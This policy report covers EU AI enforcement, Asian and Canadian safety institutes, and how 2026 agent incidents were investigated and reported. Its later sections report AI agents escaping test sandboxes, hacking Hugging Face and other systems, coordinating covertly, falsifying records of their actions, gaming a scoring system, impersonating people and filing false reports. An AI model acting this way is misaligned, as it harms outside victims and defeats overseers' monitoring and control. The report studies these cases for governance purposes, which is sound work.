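The proposed agency would take over investigations and fines under the AI Act and the two laws on large platforms, and would intervene in some data protection cases. The Commission would still decide which companies and models the rules cover. The agency would have 450 to 500 staff, about 350 of them from the Commission's existing and planned enforcement teams. Its board members would serve five-year terms and lose their posts only for serious misconduct or if they could no longer do the job. Fees from companies would provide part of its income.

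The proposal would convert an existing agency that manages health and digital funding programmes, to avoid the objection that the EU is creating yet another body. The conversion would be part of the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034.

Bruegel uses a game to explain why an independent enforcement agency might help the EU resist American threats. Suppose that enforcing a rule is worth 2 to the EU and that a tariff war would cost it 5. If the United States is certain to retaliate, enforcement leaves the EU with a loss of 3, so a Commission that controls both trade and enforcement gives in. An independent agency enforces the rule anyway. Tariffs would then hurt the United States too without stopping enforcement, so it has no reason to impose them.

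In the model, a threat can change only the fine. The US government could instead press the EU's legislators to weaken the AI Act. They have already amended it once, postponing the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027. An agency would do more to protect individual cases from US pressure than to protect the law itself.

Bruegel also reviews research on whether independent agencies do better work. A study of competition authorities in 30 countries found that those with more formal independence had a better reputation for enforcement quality. Other studies found that the benefit disappears when governments keep control in practice. A new agency would therefore need its own money and experts as well as fixed terms for its leaders.

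Despite these arguments, Bruegel recommends an agency only for the Digital Services Act and advises against moving AI enforcement to one for now, because AI changes too quickly and the law changes with it. The Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, in 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them in a hurry after ChatGPT appeared. The people who draft the next revision should be able to consult colleagues who have tested models, and they would lose those colleagues if enforcement moved to an agency.

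The Commission makes a similar case. Zenner and Koomen report that Commission insiders stress the benefits of keeping implementation and enforcement in one institution. Zenner and Koomen reply that the AI Office and the teams for the two platform laws have struggled to coordinate even on a shared problem such as deepfakes. Self-interest also plays a part. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*, reports that the Commission and national governments are reluctant to give up regulatory powers, and that the governments don't want to pay for an expensive new body.

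A 1958 court ruling also makes a transfer harder. In the Meroni case, the EU's top court held that an outside body may receive only clearly defined executive powers, not wide political discretion. The court relaxed this limit in 2014, and the EU has since let the Anti-Money Laundering Authority fine companies. Bruegel thinks most enforcement of the AI Act would fall within the relaxed limit, because it is largely checking products against set requirements. Judging whether a developer has done enough about a systemic risk is harder to reduce to such requirements.

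Benifei asks for a less drastic change, a guarantee of "operational independence" for the office, along with more money and technical staff. The Commission's anti-fraud office, OLAF, already has this kind of independence, since its head may not take instructions from the Commission or any government about investigations. A similar rule for the AI Office would keep its experts close to the people who write the law and could take effect sooner than a new agency could be set up. However, the commissioners would still decide on fines, so they could delay a fine even after the office had finished its investigation.

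The AI Act requires the Commission to review the office's powers and resources by August 2028, and to consider by August 2029 whether the EU needs a separate agency. The Commission will thus judge whether it should lose some of its own powers. The Anti-Money Laundering Authority needs about four years to go from legal creation to full operation. At that pace, an AI agency founded after the 2029 review would not be fully working before about 2033.

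## Institutes hosted by research and technology bodies: Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida asked for a Japanese AI safety institute in December 2023, and it opened two months later. Japan could move this fast because it put the institute inside an agency that already had offices, a payroll and a budget. South Korea and Singapore also put their institutes in existing research organisations, and Canada divided the work between a ministry and two research bodies.

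| Country | Host | Opened | Legal basis | Known money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) | February 2024 | Government decision | ¥380 million, then ¥8.8 billion, from supplementary budgets |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) | November 2024 | AI Basic Act, since January 2026 | Part of the science ministry's AI safety budget |
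| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | May 2024 | Government designation | S$50 million for the whole centre, from 2022 |
| Canada | Federal industry ministry, with the National Research Council and the research organisation CIFAR | November 2024 | Government decision | C$50 million over five years |

### Japan: more money than people

IPA answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency, but many other bodies have a say in the institute's work. The institute, which calls itself J-AISI, lists 12 ministries and agencies and five research and technology organisations as participants (J-AISI, 2026). Its director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo.

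J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes the institute as a "virtual organization". The participating bodies have different rules for handling information, and the layers of governance above the institute make it hard to react quickly. In March 2026 the institute had about 30 staff, some of them part-time. Several also hold posts at IPA or at RIKEN, a national research institute.

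In *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a plan for strengthening the institute, Japan's Cabinet Office concluded that J-AISI's small team lacked the resources to evaluate models or build evaluation tools itself. The team had mainly written guides for companies, and it did not check models for hidden backdoors or for attempts to manipulate users' opinions. The national research institutes had much of the necessary knowledge, but J-AISI could not direct their work.

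In September 2025 J-AISI published one of its best-known products, a free tool that companies can use to test their own AI systems. The Cabinet Office says that NEC and other contractors built a tool of this kind, apparently the same one, and that it came out under the institute's name. The tool may be useful, but J-AISI's staff learn less from commissioning tests than they would from writing them.

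The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 then provided ¥8.8 billion to strengthen the institute, 23 times as much as the previous year's supplementary budget. That is about $59 million at the exchange rate in the Cabinet Office's plan, or nearly six times the US centre's yearly budget. The institute's thirty staff could hardly spend that much on their own work. In one programme, the money passes from the Cabinet Office to the economy ministry, then to IPA and finally to private contractors, according to a Cabinet Office funding diagram.

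A supplementary budget also does not guarantee funding for later years. The Cabinet Office has considered becoming one of the institute's supervising ministries so that it could help fund the institute regularly, but this would require a change in the law. In July 2026 J-AISI still listed only the economy ministry and the Digital Agency as supervisors.

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said in December 2025 that she wanted J-AISI to have 200 staff, to match Britain. The Cabinet Office's schedule is for 60 in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028. To get there faster, it asked other ministries to lend 13 officials for one or two years each. J-AISI says limits on public pay make it hard to recruit specialists. According to an earlier Cabinet Office paper, *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, IPA was to adjust its pay rules to allow higher and more flexible salaries.

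### South Korea: a law for the institute, powers for the ministry

The Korean institute is the only one of the four with its own article in a law. It opened on November 27, 2024, as an affiliate of ETRI, a state-funded laboratory. Parliament passed that law, the AI Basic Act, the following month. It took effect on January 22, 2026, with a one-year grace period (Chung, 2026).

The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* describes the institute's task under the act as analysing safety risks and working on cooperation. Under Article 12, the science minister may "establish, designate, or operate" such an institute but does not have to, so its legal basis is weaker than it looks. A later minister could probably move the institute to another host, or let it shrink, without going back to parliament.

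The act gives the science ministry the powers over companies. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce the risks and send the ministry their results. The ministry can demand documents, investigate suspected violations and order a company to stop or correct them. Ignoring an order can bring a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), which is a small sum for a large developer. The institute can support this work with research and tests, but it cannot give orders.

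The act also provides for a separate AI Policy Center to help the government write policy and laws. It opened in June 2026 at another public agency, the National Information Society Agency (강, 2026, *인공지능정책센터 출범…AI 정책·기술 지원 맡는다*). The safety institute can therefore concentrate on technical work, but it has to share officials' attention with another new body.

The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, said in an interview shortly before its second anniversary that it had evaluated models from the government's programme to develop Korean foundation models, the general models on which other products run (김, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, 2026). He said it had also taken part in safety checks for the internet company Kakao and for the National Assembly before they put AI systems into use. These pre-deployment tests cover risks that foreign testers may miss, since the same model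 can behave less safely in Korean than in English.

Kim also wants the institute to deal with harm after AI systems are released. The institute plans to open a website in early 2027 where people can report dangerous AI behaviour, and 80 volunteers began looking for such cases in November. He has also asked the government for a test facility cut off from outside networks, so that a misbehaving agent cannot damage other systems. He does not want the institute to do every evaluation itself, because testing whether AI helps with chemical weapons and testing whether it is addictive for teenagers need quite different experts.

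Funding for this work is growing, but much more slowly than funding for building AI. The science ministry's plan for 2027 includes 27.4 billion won (roughly $19 million) for AI safety and trust, according to figures that the lawmaker Lee Ju-hee obtained and 박 (2026) reports in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. This also has to cover work on deepfakes and ethics, so the institute will get only part of it. The ministry plans to spend 224 times as much on AI performance and infrastructure, up from 36 times as much in 2024.

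### Singapore and Canada

Singapore designated an existing organisation, the Digital Trust Centre, as its AI safety institute. The centre had opened at Nanyang Technological University in 2022 and already did research on technologies for handling data safely, so the institute had scientists and a university's support from the start. It develops testing methods, and its most visible output is a detailed report on a multinational test of how models behave in different languages. In 2026 it also worked with the Korean institute on evaluating AI agents.

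Canada's institute is only partly hosted by research bodies. It belongs to the federal industry ministry, while CIFAR funds independent researchers and the National Research Council does work that the government requests. Its funding of C$50 million over five years averages C$10 million a year, even less than the US centre gets. In July 2025 it joined the UK institute in announcing the Alignment Project, which lets it take part in a larger research programme without running one alone.

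### What a host supplies and what it costs

Some hosts can offer better hiring rules as well as a payroll and a building. South Korea had just relaxed the rules for public research institutes in 2024, making it easier for ETRI to recruit from outside. Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute* reports that ETRI's president hinted at hiring Ha Jung-woo, who ran the AI innovation centre at the technology company Naver Cloud. The job went to Kim instead, but a ministry would have found it harder to consider such a candidate. In Japan, IPA's pay rules made recruitment harder.

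A new institute also gains some credibility from a respected host. ETRI developed South Korea's digital telephone exchange in the 1980s and helped introduce the country's mobile phone technology in the 1990s, so Korean engineers have reason to take the institute it hosts seriously.

But ETRI's leaders have to satisfy ministers who want it to produce more technology of that kind. In January 2026, ETRI presented its plans for the year, which focused on AI models for robots, specialised foundation models and research on artificial general intelligence. ZDNet Korea's *배 부총리 "ETRI 미래 AGI 연구한다면, 더 높은 목표 설정해야"* reports that the science minister told ETRI to aim higher, and does not mention the safety institute. An institute inside ETRI therefore competes for people and attention with projects that matter more to its host. It could also face a conflict of interest if it had to evaluate a model that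 ETRI had built.

Being an affiliate was a disadvantage from the first day. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* linked the institute's place within ETRI to a shortage of people for international work. A hosted institute also has little public profile or authority of its own. For a developer, refusing to cooperate with a research laboratory such as the Korean institute is politically easier than defying a minister.

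### Access to unreleased models

None of the four institutes had early access to Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026; outside the United States, only the UK institute did. In November, when South Korea's AI Basic Act had been in force for ten months, Kim still named access to models before release as a problem to solve. He said companies do not give testers access just because the testers want it, so South Korea needs diplomacy and new rules as well as technical skill.

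The Korean institute seems to have more success with domestic developers than with foreign ones. Companies in the government's foundation model programme have a reason to accept its tests because they depend on state support. OpenAI and Anthropic do not need that support, and South Korea is a much smaller market than the EU, so they have less reason to accept the tests.

Japan's J-AISI signed a limited memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025. It covers sharing information, developing tests and exchanging views on future technology, but the Cabinet Office's summary includes no promise of access to unreleased models. Two months later a committee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party urged the government to turn J-AISI into a body that developers ask to test their models before launch.

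Mythos made this more urgent. A draft revision of Japan's AI plan in June 2026 called for J-AISI to seek access to the latest models through both developers and foreign governments, according to Asia Today's *日정부, AI 사이버공격 대비 강화…외국정부와 최신모델 평가 협력*. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* reports that the cabinet adopted revised guidelines on July 14 that call for a much stronger institute. Seeking access through foreign governments makes sense for a small institute, but those governments can refuse, as developers can.

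Singapore and Canada do not appear to have had pre-release access to a frontier model either. More money alone probably would not get them access, since Japan has a large budget and has not gained it. A team that mostly writes guides has less to offer developers in return than the UK institute's experienced testers do.

### The international network

All four institutes belong to an international network that the United States launched in 2024 and chaired in its first year. Britain has coordinated it since November 2025. The other members are the United States, Britain, the EU, France, Australia and Kenya. J-AISI lists Kenya as a participant but names no Kenyan institute, so a country can apparently join before it has a testing body.

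The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At their fourth meeting, in San Diego in December 2025, they agreed to rename the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" as the American and British institutes had already done in their own names. The new name fairly well describes the network's most practical work, which is comparing how different countries measure the same thing.

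The members do this through joint tests. In the first, testers examined Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, and found that small differences in method could change the results. The second compared models' behaviour in ten languages, and the third tested AI agents. These tests are valuable for small institutes because each can contribute its own language and learn from more experienced testers. But the tests do not require unreleased models, so a country can take part for years without getting closer to pre-release access.

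In February 2026 the network published a document on where its members agree and still disagree about evaluation. One point of agreement, according to J-AISI's report, was that an evaluation should have a clear purpose. This is a sensible but modest point, which suggests that the field is still young.

It is hard to tell whether network membership helps an institute survive at home, because all four still exist and most have not faced a serious threat. The Korean institute faced the hardest test. President Yoon Suk Yeol's government founded it, parliament impeached him less than three weeks later, and his main opponent's party took over the presidency in June 2025. The institute kept its host and director. The AI Basic Act, which had already passed with support from both main parties, is a more likely explanation for this than network membership.

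In Japan, comparisons with foreign institutes helped supporters argue for more money. The Cabinet Office compared J-AISI's staff and budget with those of the British and American institutes and called the Japanese figures far too small, and Takaichi took her target of 200 people from Britain. Regular meetings with better-funded colleagues make the gap harder to ignore, though officials could have made the same comparison without a network. Membership helps much less when a government has lost interest, because the other members cannot pay an institute's staff or stop a minister from closing it.

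Kim's plan to have Korean test results recognised abroad could do more to protect the institute. Companies that sell AI systems in several countries may otherwise have to repeat similar tests in each one. If other members accepted the Korean results, those companies would save money and have a reason to defend the institute the next time the ministry looked for cuts.

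## Who investigated the AI break-ins of 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases in which AI agents took unauthorised actions during training or testing. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that in about half of them an agent reached somebody outside the company. Its author, who co-founded a security company, thinks the true number of cases is over 80. No government had a standing body to find out why these cases happened. The developers mostly investigated themselves, and in the most serious case OpenAI also let in three outside researchers for six days.

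### The July break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models got out of a test environment that should have kept them off the internet, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to the technical report OpenAI published on August 26, they obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories.

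Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents had carried it out. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its systems on July 19, connected it with the break-in the next day, told Hugging Face and went public on July 21.

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in the same kind of hacking test, and the staff on call said there was no need to stop the test. On July 5, after an outage, the company found that agents had taken control of an internal system. It took the system offline, made some repairs and restarted the tests on July 7. The attack began to develop the next day. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these warnings could have led to an earlier response.

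An accident investigator would probably start by asking who judged on June 27 that the test could continue, and what they knew about the team's discovery in May. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the messages between agents were, but it does not explain why the information failed to reach them. It engaged the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate its main findings, and says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company has also begun to watch its agents' written reasoning and use of tools more closely.

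### How METR came to investigate

METR is a non-profit that studies whether people could lose control of AI systems. A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, METR proposed that developers keep systematic records of misbehaving agents and investigate the worst cases in depth. It said independent researchers should ideally do this work, or at least review it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The next day, July 29, METR and OpenAI agreed on an investigation.

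Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms. METR took no payment. The three could describe the general scope and terms of the arrangement, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report. They could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an acknowledgement in the text, and they wrote that it had not.

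The agreement listed seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI had requested one of these questions, whether the design of the test contributed to the misbehaviour. It also chose the period under review, June 26 to July 13, which excluded the warnings in May and the agents' further break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after that period. The team could not examine OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation or whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

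### What evidence the investigators received

All the main evidence came from OpenAI. On the first, two-day visit, the team started with about 80 transcripts, the records of what each agent did and how it reasoned. When the team asked for more, OpenAI supplied another 200 or so and a full copy of the agents' shared message board. Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions during the investigation. The company also provided free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000.

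The team then checked whether it had enough transcripts. It picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agents that had written them (METR, 2026). Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It invited the team back for a third visit and provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had. In a new check, 99 out of 100 messages could be traced to a likely author.

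This reflects fairly well on OpenAI, which confirmed that its first selection was incomplete and then supplied most of what was missing. But the original plan was a single two-day visit, and the investigators could only ask for more time and data, not require OpenAI to provide them.

### What the team found and could not check

About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. The team searched for agents that tried to warn a human and found none, though a handful had briefly considered it.

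OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. The investigation team concluded instead that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. A company that believes the first explanation might only hide its answer keys better, which would do little to stop agents from trying to deceive the scoring system.

The team could not run the research model to see how it behaved in slightly different circumstances. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it made the most important piece of evidence unavailable.

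There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to search and summarise the transcripts. It produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that the team did not notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The team found no case in which it lied but could not rule this out.

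The transcripts were not completely reliable either. In about 7 per cent of them, agents had falsified some record of their own actions. All the examples the team found were small experiments, but more skilful falsification would be harder to see.

Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the website LessWrong praised the researchers but criticised the conditions they worked under. One thought the team far too small and its questions far too narrow. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and METR needs the company's goodwill to take part in the next investigation. This reader wanted neutral investigators to have the kind of access the transport board has.

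The comparison is useful because the transport board also relies on engineers from the companies it investigates. But an aircraft manufacturer does not choose the dates the board may examine or approve the text of its report. METR's report is still much better evidence than OpenAI's account alone, and it describes its own limits openly. However, the only account of how OpenAI's staff and managers acted comes from the company itself.

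### Anthropic's review of its own models

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed the records of 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. On July 30 it announced that Claude models had broken into outside systems in six of them. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, so the company counted three incidents. It later disclosed a fourth incident.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of why the models had behaved this way. They had been running without the usual safeguards, which is standard in such tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

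A TechRadar article complains that Anthropic mainly blamed technical and operational failures. This criticism is only partly fair, because Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also blames the models for motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. A developer that wanted to protect its product could have blamed only the configuration mistake.

Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR, which runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended only if both sides consent. The terms are better than OpenAI's. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. METR can therefore investigate whether the incidents are part of a wider pattern, which it could not do at OpenAI. But Anthropic still chose the investigator and agreed the terms with it.

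More cases came out in October. A Claude model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form had found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Anthropic itself reported the applications to the government, and the State Department processed none of them. Another Claude model had sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic's July review had covered only cybersecurity tests, so it was unlikely to find a model that misbehaved while filling in forms.

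Government testers have also had to investigate themselves. On August 4, the UK institute reported that agents had taken unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of one of its own tests. One agent used false identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The institute found no resulting harm and published its findings within weeks, but it was judging its own precautions. A testing body would therefore be an awkward choice to review incidents, since it may have caused some of them.

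### When the developer holds the logs

A developer is well placed to investigate its own incidents because it understands its systems better than anyone and can start within hours. But customers, regulators and people suing the developer will read what it publishes, which gives it a reason to be cautious. Anthropic had another reason in October, when it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

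Even an honest company influences an investigation's result when it chooses which records to search. OpenAI first selected transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and this missed about 70 per cent of the relevant activity. Outsiders can discover such a gap only if they have other records for comparison. METR had the message board, but that also came from OpenAI.

The victims' records are a better check because the developer does not control them. Hugging Face published its own timeline, and METR could confirm from the transcripts that the attack ended when Hugging Face said it had cut off access. Most victims have far less technical skill than Hugging Face, and some don't know they were attacked. TechRadar reported that OpenAI told Australia about an agent's break-in to the country's Medicare portal 84 days after it happened. A review body with subpoena power could require the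 developer, the victim and the cloud provider to hand over their records.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him he had lost the company's trust because of how he communicated with METR. He said he received no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

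Balesni similarly wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property. He denied this and called the explanation a pretext (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three researchers wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them (Scripps News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

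OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes the company's statement, which refers to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". The company denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns, and said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

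Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled. Both accounts may also be partly true. An employee whose job is to explain an incident to outside investigators often has to discuss sensitive matters, and could easily break a vague rule without meaning to. Mowshowitz notes that most outside commentators believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's history with departing staff, but that history is weak evidence about this case.

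Whoever is right, the dispute will affect future investigations, because the next engineer METR asks for an interview will know what happened to its last main contact at OpenAI. In their letter, the researchers ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside organisations. Anthropic's agreement with METR at least makes clear that Anthropic's staff may share confidential information.

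The law gives these employees little protection. California protects certain workers at AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to suitable people inside the company. METR is none of these, so employees who talk to its researchers would probably not be protected. If Congress set up a review board, it could also ban employers from punishing employees for answering the board's questions.

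### The new federal channels

In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. At its first formal meeting, the force put Emil Michael of the Pentagon, one of its four leaders, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

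The word "must" overstates the legal basis. Michael was assigned to design a procedure, and a White House task force cannot create a legal duty to report by announcing one. Developers may still comply, since the administration showed in June that it would take a company's models off the market. Choosing a Pentagon official is also delicate, because incident reports from Anthropic could help the Pentagon in its legal dispute with the company.

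On October 16, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the US testing centre wrote the document with the NSA and CISA, and that members of a NIST consortium commented on it.

The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight or the limits their operator has set. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that an action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. If an agent obeys instructions that an outsider hid in a web page, the guidance does not treat this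 as a control incident.

The two problems are different, but investigators may need weeks to find out which one they have, so a developer that waits until it is sure could report late. It would be safer to report any serious unexplained action and classify it afterwards.

A control incident can occur without affecting anyone outside the company. By this definition, OpenAI had one by July 5, when it found that agents had taken over an internal system, and arguably by June 27. If the guidance had existed and OpenAI had followed it, the government could have known before the attack on Hugging Face. The guidance also recommends restarting agents only after staff have confirmed that monitoring and containment are working and senior leaders have accepted the risk. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after the discovery.

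In voluntary guidance, NIST, the NSA and CISA ask organisations to share information on control incidents and near misses with the US testing centre and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. Cyber incident reports already required by law go to CISA. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies should also preserve the model and its environment as far as an investigation requires, tell the public what happened as early as feasible, and have independent auditors assess their controls. The company itself looks for the cause of an incident, and the guidance does not set up a government investigator.

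The guidance is least useful to victims. TechRadar points out that it addresses organisations that train or test agents, but none of the outside organisations affected in 2026 was doing either when an agent got into its systems. A hospital or police department therefore gets little advice on how to recognise such an agent or which records to keep.

NIST plans to fill some of these gaps. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST will update its main handbook on responding to computer incidents, possibly with a separate part on AI systems that malfunction or take unintended actions. NIST also wants to set out what evidence organisations should log and share. Better records would help a future review body if it had access to them.

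### California and New York

Since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of frontier models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

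The Office of Emergency Services mainly prepares for earthquakes, fires and floods. It also receives reports on AI and will publish a yearly summary without company names from 2027. The law does not make it an accident investigator, but if several reports describe the same failure, the state can at least warn people about it.

The law would also not cover many of the incidents of 2026. Most of its categories require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. OpenAI's agents falsified some records of their actions, but METR found that they were mostly trying to fool an automated scoring system and rarely a human. A company and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether such an incident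 qualifies.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours to a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The developers that the office oversees are to fund it through charges that the department divides among them. Banks and insurers already pay for the department's work this way. This gives the office some protection from state budget cuts, though the legislature still approves the department's spending. The office would need staff who understand frontier models, and a financial regulator has few of them. If it hires well, it could ask better questions about a report than California's emergency planners can.

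Federal law could still weaken both systems, since some members of Congress want to limit what states may require of frontier developers.

### The British plans

On October 12, four days before the American guidance came out, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced plans to amend the cybersecurity bill then before the House of Lords. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the amendments would cover identifying and reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, and making sure someone can properly review the serious ones. The UK institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture and digital department will also work out how to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents.

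Narayan did not say who would have to report, how quickly or to whom. He also did not say whether a new body, the institute or a regulator would do the reviews. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that the government had promised only to consider, explore or look at each measure. She added that a reporting requirement might cover only the victims (the operators of essential services) and not the AI companies.

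A reporting duty that covered only operators would leave a serious gap. A hospital can report that a strange program deleted its records, but it might not know that an AI agent was responsible, and only the developer can explain what the agent was trying to do. A duty on operators would still provide a check on developers, and the two sets of reports would be most useful together.

| Channel | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Who may investigate |
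|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael's federal process | AI developers | Federal officials, still to be named | "Immediately", though no law requires it | Undecided |
| Federal guidance | Organisations that train or test advanced agents, voluntarily | The US testing centre and the NSA | No binding deadline | The organisation itself, with outside auditors for its controls |
| California | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are at risk | No review body; the attorney general enforces the law |
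| New York, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No separate review body; the attorney general enforces the law |
| British plans | Undecided, perhaps only essential services | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

### Candid reports and legal liability

A reporting deadline like California's, which gives companies 15 days from discovery, does not help when a company is slow to discover the incident. In the Philadelphia case, the model sent its false tip on July 18, but Anthropic did not notice for 72 days and told the police in early October. The police complained about the delay. Neal Swaelens, who runs a security company, told Infosecurity Magazine that compulsory reporting must therefore come with better monitoring of what agents are doing. He sells security products, but Anthropic's slow discovery supports his argument.

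A reporting law can also give companies a reason to investigate less carefully. A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards were too weak. Hoefer notes that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same information. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to report only the minimum and write down as little as possible.

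GovAI, a think tank that studies AI governance, has examined this problem in its work on incident reporting. According to Hoefer, GovAI recommends that reporting systems also cover near misses and that governments find ways to encourage early and candid reports. Encouragement matters most for near misses, because somebody usually notices a serious accident, but a company can keep a near miss secret.

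Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, the US space agency. NASA is a suitable recipient because it cannot punish a pilot, and it removes names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

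The new American channels all draw a less clear line between the body that receives reports and the body that enforces the rules. New York's reports will go to an office inside a regulator. California's emergency office cannot fine anyone, but the state's attorney general can. The federal guidance directs companies partly to the NSA, which has its own interest in any software flaw an AI agent discovers.

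Copying the aviation system would not be simple either. A pilot who reports a mistake is one person who could lose a licence, while an AI developer is a large company that may have harmed thousands of people. If reporting protected the company from lawsuits, the company could report everything promptly and leave the victims with the costs. Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police also needed to know what had happened to them, and a fully confidential report to the government would not have ensured that they found out.

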